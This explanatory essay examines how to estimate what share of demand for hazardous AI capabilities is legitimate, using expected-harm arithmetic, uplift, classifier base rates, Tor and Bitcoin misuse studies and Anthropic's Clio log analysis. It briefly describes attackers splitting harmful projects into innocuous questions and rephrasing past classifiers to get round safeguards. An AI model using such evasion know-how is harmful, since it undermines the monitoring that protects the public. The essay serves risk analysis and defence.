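# Estimating how much demand for hazardous-seeming AI capabilities is legitimate

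## What the share of legitimate demand is and why it does not settle the matter

The legitimate share of demand for an AI capability is the fraction of that demand that comes from lawful, non-harmful purposes. It matters when a capability is dual use, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful ends. A language model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair its systems or help a criminal break into them. A model that explains how viruses evade the immune system can also be used for good or harm. AI companies have to decide who may use such capabilities, and a common argument against restricting access is that nearly everyone who asks has a good reason. That argument rests on an empirical claim about the legitimate share, or about its complement, the misuse rate, which is the fraction of demand intended for harm.

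The wording of a request rarely reveals its purpose. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher asks this to design a vaccine that provokes the right immune response, but someone who wants a virus to evade existing immunity could ask it in the same words. The model has only the text and whatever users say about themselves, which an attacker can make up. An attacker can also split a plainly harmful project into ordinary questions, each of which a model would answer. Sorting questions into good and bad ones is therefore not enough to work out the misuse rate, which also requires some knowledge of the people asking.

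Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, approaches the problem by imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message. Because the model cannot tell them apart, its choice of reply is in effect a policy for all of them. The right policy depends on the share of users who are honest, but also on two things the share does not measure: how much the reply would help those users and how much harm it would let the others do.

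### Four readings of "mostly harmful"

People who call a capability mostly harmful or mostly legitimate may be counting different things. For example, a hypothetical service might have 1,000 users, of whom 990 are honest and ten are extortionists. The honest users send ten requests each, and every request is worth $20 to them. The extortionists run scripts and send 200 requests each. They take $300,000 from their victims, whose total expected losses, including downtime and repairs, are $1.2 million.

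| Counted by | Legitimate | Harmful | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 990 | 10 | 1% harmful |
| Requests | 9,900 | 2,000 | 17% harmful |
| Value to the user | $198,000 | $300,000 | 60% harmful |
| Expected harm | $198,000 of benefit | $1.2 million of damage | damage is six times the benefit |

All four rows describe the same service in the same month. The count of people shows how many customers an identity check would inconvenience, and the count of requests matters to whoever has to review them. Value to the user shows which users the service depends on for revenue. Only the comparison of expected harm with benefit, which is not a share, bears directly on whether the world is better off with the service.

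The denominator, the total against which harmful uses are counted, can change the result as much as the unit does. Wybitul estimates from Anthropic's published usage data that about 0.85% of queries concern pathogens. At that share, if a company divides its biological misuse cases by all queries instead of by pathogen queries, the rate it reports will be more than a hundred times lower, though both rates are correct.

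For a long time researchers assumed what share of demand was legitimate. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) compiled 510 harmful requests for *HarmBench*, a test of whether models refuse them, and tried to leave out any that people might make for good reasons. As an example of what to leave out, they gave a request for instructions on inserting custom DNA into a virus, because the students and researchers who could benefit "plausibly greatly outnumber adversaries", though they offered no count. This claim about the number of people is very likely true, and it may have been good enough for choosing test questions. It does not settle whether a model should answer, since a developer can accept that researchers are the great majority and still refuse.

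### Expected harm and the break-even misuse rate

Three quantities are needed besides the misuse rate. Let *b* be the benefit of a legitimate request, *q* the added chance that a malicious request ends in damage because the model answered it, and *H* the size of that damage. Then:

Expected harm = number of malicious requests × *q* × *H*

Total benefit = number of legitimate requests × *b*

If *m* is the misuse rate, the two totals are equal when *m* × *q* × *H* = (1 − *m*) × *b*, so the break-even misuse rate is *b* / (*b* + *qH*). When *qH* is far larger than *b*, as it usually is with catastrophic harms, this is very nearly *b* / (*qH*).

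This example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic; the real risk of a biological attack is much harder to estimate. A model receives 1,000,000 requests about a hazardous technique, and 100 of them are malicious, so demand is 99.99% legitimate. Answering a legitimate request is worth $20, while answering a malicious one adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that costs $10 billion. The honest users together gain about $20 million, but the expected harm is 100 × 1/1,000 × $10 billion, or $1 billion, which is fifty times as much. Each malicious request carries $10 million of expected harm, enough to cancel the benefit of half a million honest ones. Benefit and harm are equal when about 2 requests in a million are malicious. Demand would then be 99.9998% legitimate, which few people would distinguish from 99.99%.

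With mild harms the result can flip. Suppose the capability is writing urgent payment reminders. Small firms use it to chase overdue invoices and fraudsters use it to chase invented ones, and of a million requests the fraudsters send 600,000. A successful fraud costs the victim $500, but the tool adds only 1 in 100 to the chance of success, since most recipients ignore such messages and fraudsters can write their own. Expected harm is $5 per malicious request, $3 million in all. The firms' 400,000 requests, at $20 each, bring in $8 million. Most of the demand is criminal, yet a ban would do more harm than good. The break-even rate here is 80%. (The shortcut *b* / (*qH*) would give 400%, which is a sign that *qH* is too small for it.)

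Anthropic says some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one in 1,000, or one in a million, of the people asking could use them to harm others. It says other tasks are fine to perform even if most of the people asking mean ill, because the possible harm is low or the benefit to everyone else is high. If the benefit per request is $20, the formula implies that refusing at one in 1,000 makes sense if a malicious request carries about $20,000 of expected harm, and refusing at one in a million makes sense if it carries about $20 million.

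Expected harm also grows with the number of users, even if the legitimate share stays the same. CivAI's online explainer *How Far Will AI Go?* illustrates this with made-up figures. It assumes that 0.001% of the people who could carry out an attack would do so. As AI gives more help, the number who could rises from 30,000 to 200,000 and then to 1.5 million, and the number of attackers rises from none to two to fifteen.

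The weakest estimate in this calculation may be *b*. Twenty dollars is roughly what an answer might save a researcher in time, but some of these researchers are working on vaccines, and their work protects people who never sent a request. If each legitimate request also cut the chance of the same $10 billion disaster by one in ten million, it would be worth another $1,000. The total benefit would then be about $1.02 billion, slightly more than the expected harm. A defender of open access could therefore accept the estimated size of the catastrophe and would only need to show that legitimate users make it slightly less likely. That claim is about as hard to verify as the claims about attackers.

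The formula also counts each request as a separate risk. If one determined person sent all 100 malicious requests, the total risk might be closer to that of one attack than of a hundred, and it would make more sense to count attackers. A 1 in 10 chance of a $10 billion disaster also has the same expected value as a certain loss of $1 billion, but many people would pay extra to avoid the disaster, which lowers the acceptable misuse rate further.

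### Why *q* has to be uplift

In the formula, *q* should be the uplift, meaning the chance of success that the model adds. Suppose an attacker would succeed 2 times in 1,000 using search engines, textbooks and existing software, and 3 times in 1,000 with the model as well. A refusal removes only the difference, 1 in 1,000, so using the full 3 in 1,000 would overstate threefold what a refusal achieves. If the attacker could do just as well without the model, *q* is zero, and so is the expected harm from answering, however many of the askers are criminals. If a model makes a successful attack more damaging but no more likely, the quantity to use is the expected damage with the model minus the expected damage without it.

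The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for developers, takes the same position and considers only the additional risk a model introduces. One reason it gives is that harm usually requires a chain of tasks, and a model helps with only some of them. An attacker may still lack a laboratory or a way to distribute its products, and controls on dangerous materials may affect the real risk more than a chatbot's answers do.

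A chatbot's answers to harmful requests can look far more alarming than they are if nobody compares them with what a search engine provides. In a 2023 exercise that became well known among policymakers, students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) point out in *The PPOu Framework* that the exercise did not test whether the chatbot was any better than Google. Later studies that did make a comparison had less clear-cut results. Mazeika and colleagues also ran a small check, in which one of them took 20 random requests from each of several test sets and spent ten minutes trying to fulfil them with Google. The search succeeded for 55% of the requests from one older set, 50% from another, and none of the HarmBench requests that came with detailed context. One person's searching is weak evidence, but it suggests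 that answering about half the requests in the older sets would give an attacker little that a search engine would not.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that a useful measure of uplift should specify the actor, what that actor already has, the bottleneck the model removes, and the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. It should also record which physical constraints remain and whether the capability strengthens defence. *q* therefore depends on who is using the model, and a graduate student in virology, a well-funded state laboratory and a teenager would each need a separate figure.

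Anthropic considers more than uplift in its guidance for Claude. It counts free availability as a reason to answer, and it wants Claude to explain which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. But it wants Claude to hesitate over step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases at home, even if the user could find them elsewhere, because supplying them without hesitation would be out of character. This is a judgment about Claude's conduct, so it cannot be derived from any value of *q*.

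### Why *q* and *H* are less certain than the share

A company can estimate the share of legitimate requests by sampling and labelling its own logs, although some labels will be wrong. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there are no cases from which to estimate how likely it is or how much harm it would do. Researchers also cannot give a model to a terrorist group to see how the group uses it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that realistically imitating an attacker may be too dangerous or unethical to attempt, that the few people with the relevant expertise are hard to find, and that a more rigorous test may not confirm a worrying score on a cheap one.

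Goldstein and Sastry offer the most orderly way to reduce this uncertainty. Their framework for assessing a particular malicious use of a particular system has three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use.

Plausibility is whether the system can produce the harmful behaviour even once. Testers usually check this by red-teaming, where they act as attackers and try to draw the behaviour out. A success shows that *q* could be above zero, but a failure is weaker evidence because a better prompt, an added tool or further training might have worked, and testers cannot know when they have tried enough. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem.

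Performance is how well, how reliably and how cheaply the system does the task, and measuring it helps show how large *q* is. Researchers use written tests, experiments and comparisons with the tools that attackers already have. Few malicious uses can be tested as directly as faking public opinion. In one field experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, researchers sent 7,132 US state legislators letters from supposed constituents, some written by people and some by a language model. Legislators answered the model's letters only a few percent less often, which suggests that faking public opinion this way would work.

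Observed use is what people do in practice, and it bears directly on the misuse rate. The evidence comes from companies' monitoring, journalists, open-source investigators, and incident databases. It can contradict expectations, as in an example Goldstein and Sastry recount. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that public encryption code would let the Soviets break into American networks, but the trouble came from criminals who used encryption to hide. Many cases go undetected, however, and if they differ systematically from the known ones, collecting more known cases can make the bias worse. A count of known offenders is therefore a minimum and may be unrepresentative. It can also become outdated as models change. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) described attackers' adoption of AI as still low, but that finding applies to the models of early 2025.

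In the worked example, if *q* is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, expected harm drops to $10 million, half of the benefit, and the capability should stay open. If *q* is 1 in 100, expected harm is $10 billion. Two well-informed people could easily hold these two estimates, which differ by a factor of a thousand, while agreeing that 99.99% of demand is legitimate. Errors in the misuse rate matter just as much, because doubling the share of malicious requests also doubles the expected harm. The rate therefore needs to be right to within a small factor, and "well over 99% legitimate" is too vague to be useful.

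### Finding the malicious requests

If a company could pick out the 100 malicious requests and answer the rest, most of the dilemma would disappear. Companies try to do this with a classifier, a separate automated system that labels requests or answers as allowed or not. Suppose the classifier catches 99% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Of the million requests in the example, it would flag 99 malicious ones and 9,999 innocent ones, or about a hundred false positives for every malicious request caught.

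The cause is the rarity of misuse. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a study of whether language models acting as judges can spot hidden intentions in other models, gives the general formula for precision, the fraction of flags that are correct:

Precision = (detection rate × *m*) / (detection rate × *m* + false positive rate × (1 − *m*))

With the same classifier and different misuse rates, a million requests produce these results:

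| Misuse rate | Malicious requests flagged | Innocent requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 8% | 79,200 | 9,200 | 90% |
| 5% | 49,500 | 9,500 | 84% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

A developer who tests a classifier on a set that is half harmful and half harmless will get the results in the top row, but may get those in the bottom row once the classifier is in use. Statisticians call neglecting this effect the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied it to systems that watch computer networks for break-ins and concluded that, on reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in their performance. The same is true in the example, where raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would catch one more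 malicious request. To make half of the flags correct, the company would have to cut the false positive rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

Actual detectors often do worse than the invented one. In *Unknown Unknowns*, precision had already collapsed at a prevalence of 5%, where the classifier in the table still has 84% precision. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested whether language models can predict an AI system's unethical action before it happens. It assumed a base rate of 8%, borrowed from the rate of malicious user queries for lack of a better figure. That is 800 times the misuse rate in the example, yet no model met the paper's lenient standard of catching at least three quarters of the cases and being right in at least 70% of its alarms.

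One remedy is to wait for further signals before acting, as *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes for computer networks. If the users behind the 10,098 flagged requests each sent another of the same kind, the classifier would again flag about 98 malicious users and 100 innocent ones, so about half of those flags would be correct. This works only if the classifier's errors are independent. The classifier will flag a virologist whose ordinary work resembles an attacker's every day. Waiting also means answering the first request, and one answer may be all an attacker needs.

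A filter with low precision can still be worth using. In the example, blocking every flagged request prevents $990 million of expected harm and costs the innocent users about $200,000. In the payment reminder case, if fraudsters send only 1% of the requests, the same classifier flags 9,900 fraudulent requests and 9,900 honest ones. Its precision is much higher, at 50%, but blocking those requests prevents $49,500 of harm and destroys $198,000 of benefit. Precision does limit which actions a flag can justify. A 1% chance that the sender is malicious may be reason enough to withhold an answer about a pathogen, but it is nowhere near enough to ban someone or report them to the police.

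### When to restrict the capability

In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) combine harm and detection in one calculation. They start from what they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, which is that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones. To judge an intervention, they multiply two ratios. The Value Ratio is the ratio of the number of misuses to the number of uses, multiplied by the ratio of the average harm of a misuse to the average value of a use. The Targetedness Ratio is the ratio of the intervention's true positive rate to its false positive rate, multiplied by the ratio of its average effect on the misuses it reaches to its average effect on the uses. (Their prose inverts this second ratio, but the version here follows their equation, in which a higher number means better targeting.) When the product is above 1, the harm the intervention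 prevents exceeds the benefit it destroys.

For the hazardous technique, the Value Ratio is about 50. A complete ban affects everyone equally, so its Targetedness Ratio is 1 and the product stays at 50. The classifier has a Targetedness Ratio of 99, which raises the product to about 4,950. For the payment reminders, with 60% fraud, the Value Ratio is 0.375, so a ban fails the test, while the classifier passes easily at about 37. The effect terms can lower these results. If nine out of ten blocked attackers rephrase and get their answer anyway, the classifier's figure falls by a factor of ten. All the uncertainty about *q* and *H* is in the "average harm of a misuse" term, so the product is only as reliable as that term.

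Perhaps for this reason, Anderljung and Hazell do not rest their case on the equation. They describe a chain in which someone acquires a capability, misuses it, and causes harm, and society then responds. Intervening at the start tends to be blunt because little is known yet about what the person will do. Societies mostly prefer to limit the damage or punish the culprit. Restricting the capability itself is warranted, they argue, when later interventions are not enough, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to do it.

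Their toxin-prediction example meets all three fairly well. In 2021 two researchers took a drug-discovery program that penalised toxicity, made it reward toxicity instead, and within hours had a list of more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The harm from a chemical attack is difficult to limit, and punishment comes too late for the victims. A developer could keep such a program on its own servers, block outputs above some level of toxicity, and set up an approval process for scientists who need those outputs to develop countermeasures. Even if drug discovery does more good than the misuse does harm, Anderljung and Hazell think the possible damage is large enough in absolute terms to justify a well-targeted restriction despite its drawbacks.

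Spear phishing, the sending of deceptive messages tailored to one victim, meets the targeting condition less well. A good phishing email reads much like a marketing email, so a filter strict enough to stop phishing would also interfere with marketing. Anderljung and Hazell would leave the ability to write such messages largely unrestricted and have developers keep advanced models on their own servers, where measures such as tracing a text to its source can help people respond after an attack.

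## How researchers counted illicit use of Tor and Bitcoin

The break-even calculation requires a misuse rate that is accurate to within a small factor. Researchers have tried for more than a decade to measure this rate for the anonymity network Tor and the digital currency Bitcoin, but their results differ by far more than that. Figures from the two best-known studies of Tor include 2%, 7% and more than 80%. For cryptocurrency, published estimates range from 0.14% to 46%. These numbers count different things, and few of them are plainly wrong.

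### Sites, requests and users on Tor

Tor passes a user's encrypted traffic through three volunteer-run servers, called relays, so that no single relay can link the user to the site they are visiting. It can also hide a website. The visitor and the site each connect to a meeting point through their own relays, so each one's location stays hidden from the other.

To reach a hidden site, a visitor's software must look it up in a directory split across about 3,000 relays, which anyone can volunteer to run. Owen and Savage (2015), in *The Tor Dark Net*, ran 40 relays for six months and logged which sites appeared in the directory and how often each was looked up. They saw only a small part of the directory each day, but each site's entry moves daily to a new, effectively random place, so over six months they covered the whole directory many times. They estimated that about 45,000 hidden sites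 were active at any one time. Towards the end of the study, they downloaded the sites' text and sorted the sites by hand. They didn't download images because some would be illegal to possess.

Drug sites were the largest category by a small margin. Sites whose titles indicated sexual abuse, typically of children, made up 2% of all sites but drew more than 80% of the requests. One of them received about 168,000 requests a day, about twenty times as many as the drug market Silk Road.

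Even the share of hidden sites that carry child sexual abuse material is uncertain. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* (2024) cites a 2013 survey that found such material on 17.6% of 1,171 hidden sites, and a 2014 estimate that works out to about 8%. Part of the difference may come from how researchers classified the sites. When Owen and Savage could not tell whether a site offered abuse material or legal pornography, they classed it as pornography, because they could not lawfully look at the pictures.

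The 80% figure was soon applied too broadly. Smithsonian Magazine's *Pedophiles Seem to Make Up a Huge Chunk of Anonymized Web Traffic* described the study correctly in its text, but its headline extended the result to anonymous browsing in general. Most people use Tor to visit ordinary websites, and Owen and Savage had not measured that traffic.

In *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network cluster disproportionately in free countries*, Jardine, Lindner and Owenson (2020) used a wider denominator, all of Tor's daily users. They collected data during most of 2019 from entry relays, the first of the three relays that a user's traffic passes through. For each country and day, they calculated the share of users who connected to hidden sites and treated it as the share likely to be using Tor for harm. This share averaged 6.7% overall, with 7.8% in countries that the American organisation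 Freedom House rates as free, 6.7% in those it rates as partly free and 4.8% in those it rates as not free.

Lindner divides the countries with the most Tor users into two groups in *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?*, a blog post about the results. In the United States, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, a somewhat higher share of users visit hidden sites, while in Iran, Russia and China the overwhelming majority go to the ordinary web. New Zealand and Liechtenstein have unusually high shares of hidden-site visitors but few users. Lindner concludes that Tor's potential harms are concentrated in rich, free countries, and that people under repressive governments get a disproportionate share of the benefits.

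The 6.7% is an average over countries, so Liechtenstein counts for as much as the United States. Suppose one country has 100 users, 10 of whom visit hidden sites, and another has 100,000 users, 4,000 of whom do. The average of the two countries' rates is 7%, but only about 4% of all the users visit hidden sites. Someone who wants to know how many people a ban on Tor would affect needs the second figure.

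The Tor Project, the non-profit that maintains the software, objects that visiting a hidden site is only a proxy for illicit use. Owen and Savage's data partly support this, since the hidden sites they found included a version of the search engine DuckDuckGo, which received about 1,200 requests a day, and platforms where journalists receive documents from whistleblowers. Lindner concedes that some hidden sites are harmless and that some use of Tor on the ordinary web is harmful, but thinks it would be naive to deny that most traffic to hidden sites goes to harmful content. That is probably right, but it is less clear that most visitors to hidden sites go there for harmful content, because a few heavy users can generate most of the requests, and the 2020 study did not examine what individual users did. The proxy counts harmless visits to hidden sites as illicit and misses anyone who uses Tor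 to attack an ordinary website, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 6.7%.

The Tor Project's other objection is that automated traffic can distort the counts. Police forces and child-protection groups run programs that check abuse sites, and an attacker might flood a site's directory entries to knock it offline. Owen and Savage answer that a visitor's software stores a directory entry, so a crawler is likely to register only about once a day. They add that most of the abuse sites turned up on several random days, so an attack would have had to last for most of the study. Crawlers or attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the whole 80%. The study still counted requests rather than people, and Owen and Savage say their figures fall somewhere between the number of visits and the number of visitors. They warn against converting them into numbers of users.

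The 80% leaves out many requests sent automatically by machines, because it covers only sites that Owen and Savage could download and classify. Many computers infected with malicious software were still trying to get instructions from hidden sites that no longer existed. Four addresses belonging to one such network, Sefnit, together drew nearly 2 million requests a day, almost twelve times as many as the abuse site with 168,000. If Owen and Savage had included Sefnit, the share of requests for abuse material would have been lower and the share connected with crime of some kind might have been higher, though the computers sending the requests belonged to victims of the malicious software.

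In the average country in 2019, about 7% of Tor users visited hidden sites, so at most 7% could have been looking for abuse material there. This is compatible with 80% of requests to hidden sites being for such material, because that figure is a share of hidden-site requests, not of all Tor users.

### Two ways of finding illegal Bitcoin users

Bitcoin's blockchain is a public record of every payment, but it identifies payers and recipients only by strings of characters called addresses. In *Sex, drugs, and bitcoin*, Foley, Karlsen and Putniņš (2019) analysed this record from its beginning in January 2009 to April 2017. They first grouped addresses into users. If one payment draws on addresses A and B, and another on B and C, the same person presumably controls all three. This method often fails to link addresses that belong to the same person, so there were fewer people than the 106 million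 "users" they counted.

Foley and colleagues then looked for users with known links to crime and found 6.2 million. Nearly all of these had sent bitcoin to, or received it from, one of 17 darknet markets, hidden sites that sell mostly drugs. Police had seized bitcoin from another 1,016, and 448 had posted their addresses in darknet forums. The researchers used two methods to estimate how many illegal users they had missed.

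Network cluster analysis classifies users by whom they trade with. It starts by putting the 6.2 million known users in an illegal community and everyone else in a legal one. It then goes through the users one by one and moves anyone who trades disproportionately with the other community. Each move changes the communities, so it repeats this until a complete pass moves nobody. Known users can move too, so someone who bought drugs once but otherwise dealt with legal users would end up in the legal community.

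Detection-controlled estimation starts from the fact that criminals who get caught are not a random sample of criminals. Let *I* be the probability that a user is mainly engaged in illegal activity, and *D* the probability that an illegal user gets detected. The data reveal only how many users are both, which depends on the product:

Probability that a user is a detected illegal user = *I* × *D*

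Probability that a user is legal or undetected = 1 − *I* × *D*

About 6% of users were in the detected group. This could mean that 6% of users were criminals and all of them were caught, or that 24% were criminals and a quarter were caught. To distinguish between such cases, Foley and colleagues needed variables that affected either the probability of illegal use or the probability of detection, but not both. They treated the use of "tumbling" services, which swap a user's coins for others to hide where they came from, as a sign of illegal activity. Tumbling would not have protected anyone from the police seizures, which took everything in a market's accounts. One variable for detection was whether the user had started before October 2013, when the FBI first seized a darknet market, since later arrivals could only be caught in later seizures. The model estimates both probabilities together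 by finding the values that make the observed pattern of detections most likely.

Cluster analysis classified 29% of users as illegal and detection-controlled estimation 23%. They agreed more closely on transactions, at 45.7% and 46.7%. The averages of the two methods are in the right-hand column:

| Counted by | Known illegal users only | With inferred users |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 6% | 26% |
| Transactions | 32% | 46% |
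| Dollar value | 13% | 23% |
| Bitcoin held | 45% | 49% |

The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than Foley and colleagues suggest. The methods rest on different assumptions, but both start from the same 6.2 million people, so a mistake in that group would affect both results. The tumbling assumption could also lead to overcounting. Foley and colleagues say legal users have little reason to pay for concealment, but some people do not want strangers to be able to trace their spending. The methods may also miss some illegal users, because the known users were mostly customers and sellers on darknet markets. Ransomware gangs or money launderers who never deal with those markets may behave differently.

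### Why the industry's estimates are so much lower

Companies that trace cryptocurrency payments publish annual estimates of illicit use across many currencies. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (Chainalysis, 2025) put the illicit share of transaction volume at 0.14% for 2024. For 2025, Fortune (2026) reports that Chainalysis found a slightly higher share, still below 1%. The *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (TRM Labs, 2026) gives 1.2%.

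Both companies sell their tracing tools to governments and cryptocurrency businesses, so they have a commercial interest in reporting both a large dollar total and a small percentage. The large total gives customers a reason to buy the tools, and the small percentage reassures those whose business depends on cryptocurrency being respectable. TRM Labs opens its report with a record $158 billion in illicit payments and a declining illicit share. These incentives are a reason to look closely at how the companies count, but most of the gap between 46% and about 1% has other causes.

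The estimates differ partly because they use different units. The firms measure dollar value, while Foley and colleagues' 46% is a share of the number of transactions. Their share by value is 23%, because illegal users made smaller payments. The estimates also differ in how much they rely on inference. Chainalysis and TRM Labs mainly count money received by addresses that they have tied to particular criminals or sanctioned organisations, although Chainalysis has begun to add some suspected addresses. If Foley and colleagues had measured value and counted only their known illegal users, their figure would have been 13%, which is still more than ten times the firms' figures.

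Much of the remaining difference comes from how each side treats a criminal's ordinary payments. Foley and colleagues classify people, so they count everything an illegal user does with bitcoin as illegal. Chainalysis looks for money arriving at illicit addresses. It generally leaves out conventional crimes that use cryptocurrency for payment, such as offline drug trafficking, because they look like legal transactions on the blockchain. The estimates also differ in dollars, which a disagreement about the denominator cannot explain. Foley and colleagues estimated $76 billion a year of illegal activity in bitcoin alone as of April 2017, while Chainalysis's first estimate for 2024, across many currencies and after years of growth, was $40.9 billion.

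### The same transactions under two denominators

The denominator matters too, and Foley and colleagues' published figures make it possible to see how much. They wanted to measure trade in goods and services, so they removed 88.4 million transactions by exchanges, where people swap bitcoin for dollars or other currencies, often to speculate. They also removed 144.7 million payments of less than $1, many of them tests, tips or messages. That left 302.8 million transactions, of which about 140 million were illegal. Putting the removed transactions back, and assuming for the moment that all of them were legal, gives these results:

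| Transactions counted | Total | Illegal share |
|---|---|---|
| Payments of $1 or more, without exchanges | 302.8 million | 46% |
| The same, with exchanges | 391.2 million | 36% |
| The same, with exchanges and payments under $1 | 535.9 million | 26% |

The first and last rows describe the same behaviour. The 26% matches the share of illegal users only by coincidence. The true figure for the last row is probably somewhat higher, since people who buy drugs with bitcoin often get it from an exchange. Restoring the tiny payments would change almost nothing when measured by value, because together they were less than 0.0001% of the money.

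Which row to use depends on the question. A police force that wants to know what share of bitcoin payments is criminal has good reason to leave out speculation. A legislator considering a ban on bitcoin should count speculation, whatever value they put on it, because the ban would cover that too.

The tracing firms choose different transactions to count. Since its 2025 report, Chainalysis has counted only transactions with at least one party it can identify, and it leaves out transfers between two personal wallets. Foley and colleagues did nearly the opposite, removing exchanges, which are among the easiest parties to identify, and keeping payments between individuals. TRM Labs publishes two shares for 2025. Illicit activity was 1.2% of the transaction volume it could attribute, but illicit recipients took in 2.7% of the money that left exchanges and similar services. TRM Labs prefers the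 second measure because traders can pass the same funds around many times, which inflates total volume without adding new money. In January 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025* quoted the TRM Labs report as giving 1.5%, but the published version now gives 1.2%. Both give the same $158 billion for illicit activity, so the denominator had presumably changed.

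### Years, revisions and changes in the law

The mix of Bitcoin users also changed. Foley and colleagues estimate that there were about 21 million illegal users and 21 million legal ones at the beginning of 2016, and about 27 million illegal users and 77 million legal ones by April 2017. The illegal share of users fell from half to about a quarter, even though the number of illegal users rose by almost 30%.

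Some of the decline came from illegal users switching to other currencies. In August 2016 AlphaBay, a large darknet market, began to accept Monero, a currency designed to be harder to trace. Foley and colleagues estimate that illegal users then made about 90,000 fewer bitcoin transactions a day than they otherwise would have, compared with about 217,000 a day before. Many of them were probably still buying the same drugs with another currency. Chainalysis's 2025 report excludes Monero, so its total omits business that moves there.

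Estimates of illicit flows also tend to be too low for recent years, because investigators take time to identify criminal addresses. Chainalysis first reported $24.2 billion for 2023 and raised the figure to $46.1 billion a year later. Its estimate for 2024 was then $40.9 billion, which suggested a fall, though Chainalysis warned that the number would grow. Torpey's *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025* gives a revised 2024 figure of $57.2 billion, which is higher than the $46.1 billion for 2023. A fair comparison between two years would use estimates made after the same delay.

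What counts as "illicit" can change from one year to the next. Payments in A7A5, a digital token tied to the rouble and now under sanctions, account for $72 billion of TRM Labs' total for 2025, or almost half. In an interview for PYMNTS's *Crypto Crime Hits Record Levels as Nation-States Dodge Sanctions*, Chainalysis's head of research said that receiving a sanctioned token is itself a violation. TRM Labs acknowledges that not all of the payments are attempts to evade sanctions and that they include wider economic activity aligned with the Russian state. Whether they belong in a misuse rate depends on whether the aim is to measure lawbreaking or harm. The break-even formula uses harm, and a dollar of trade in A7A5 does not do the same harm as a dollar paid to a ransomware gang.

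### What a count of AI use would have to state

An AI company that wanted to publish the misuse rate for a hazardous capability would face the same choices. It would have to say whether it counted people, accounts or requests, and how it treated the rest of an account's activity once one request turned out to be harmful. If an account sent 500 requests and three were part of an attack, a company that labelled requests would count three, while one that labelled users, as Foley and colleagues did, could count all 500.

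The company would also have to define the total. It could count everything users send or only requests about the capability in question, and it could include or exclude blocked requests and those sent by automated programs. Software that sends thousands of requests for one customer could dominate the count, as Sefnit did on Tor, so a sensible report would give the count both with and without such traffic.

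Readers would need separate figures for the harmful requests that investigators had confirmed and those that a classifier or statistical model had inferred. They would also need the company's definition of harm, because a request can break its rules without threatening anyone. The report should give the period it covers and the date of the count, and the company should recount the same period later, when it has discovered more of the misuse. The report should also list the products it covers, since misuse may fall on one service only because attackers have switched to another.

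Above all, the company should publish the counts behind the percentage, including how many requests each filter removed. Foley and colleagues did this, so a reader who disagrees with their decision to leave out exchanges can add them back and get 36%.

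## What chatbot logs show about harmful requests

An AI company can measure misuse more directly than researchers who studied Tor and Bitcoin could, because it has the text of most of the requests it receives. Estimating a misuse rate from that text requires sampling requests or conversations, labelling each one as harmful or not, counting the harmful ones, and correcting the count for labelling mistakes. Most of the large published studies don't make that correction, and most were designed to describe ordinary use, so they are more useful for learning how to measure misuse of a hazardous capability than for estimating how common it is.

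### Grouping conversations with Clio

Anthropic had far more conversations than people could read, and reading them would have intruded on users' privacy. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system of the same name that the company built, in which language models read the conversations and analysts see only summaries of groups. For each conversation, a model writes a short description of some attribute, such as the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Software converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar descriptions, and a standard algorithm groups descriptions whose embeddings are close together. A model then reads samples from each group and writes a title and a summary. Clio arranges the thousands of groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

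To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. That is accurate enough for common uses such as web and mobile app development, which made up more than 10% of a million Claude conversations, but not for a topic that appears ten times in a million. At a 6% error rate, 60,000 of a million conversations would be misplaced. If only one in 1,000 of those landed in the rare category, it would contain 60 misplaced conversations and ten correct ones.

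Clio's privacy rules also remove rare topics, because they discard any group with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information might leak from Clio's summaries, gives a minimum of 50 chats as an example. In a sample of a million conversations, that minimum would hide any topic rarer than 50 per million, whereas the break-even misuse rate in the earlier catastrophe example was about 2 per million. Collecting 50 conversations at that rate would take a sample of 25 million, which would cost about $12,000 at the 2024 price. That cost is a minor obstacle, but Clio's grouping algorithm might scatter the 50 conversations among larger groups. Tamkin and colleagues warn that the algorithm handles rare topics poorly and that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

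Anthropic's safety staff run Clio without the minimum group size and can trace the results to accounts. This let them find a network of automated accounts all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the company's rules, so a person labelling conversations one at a time would have counted no misuse.

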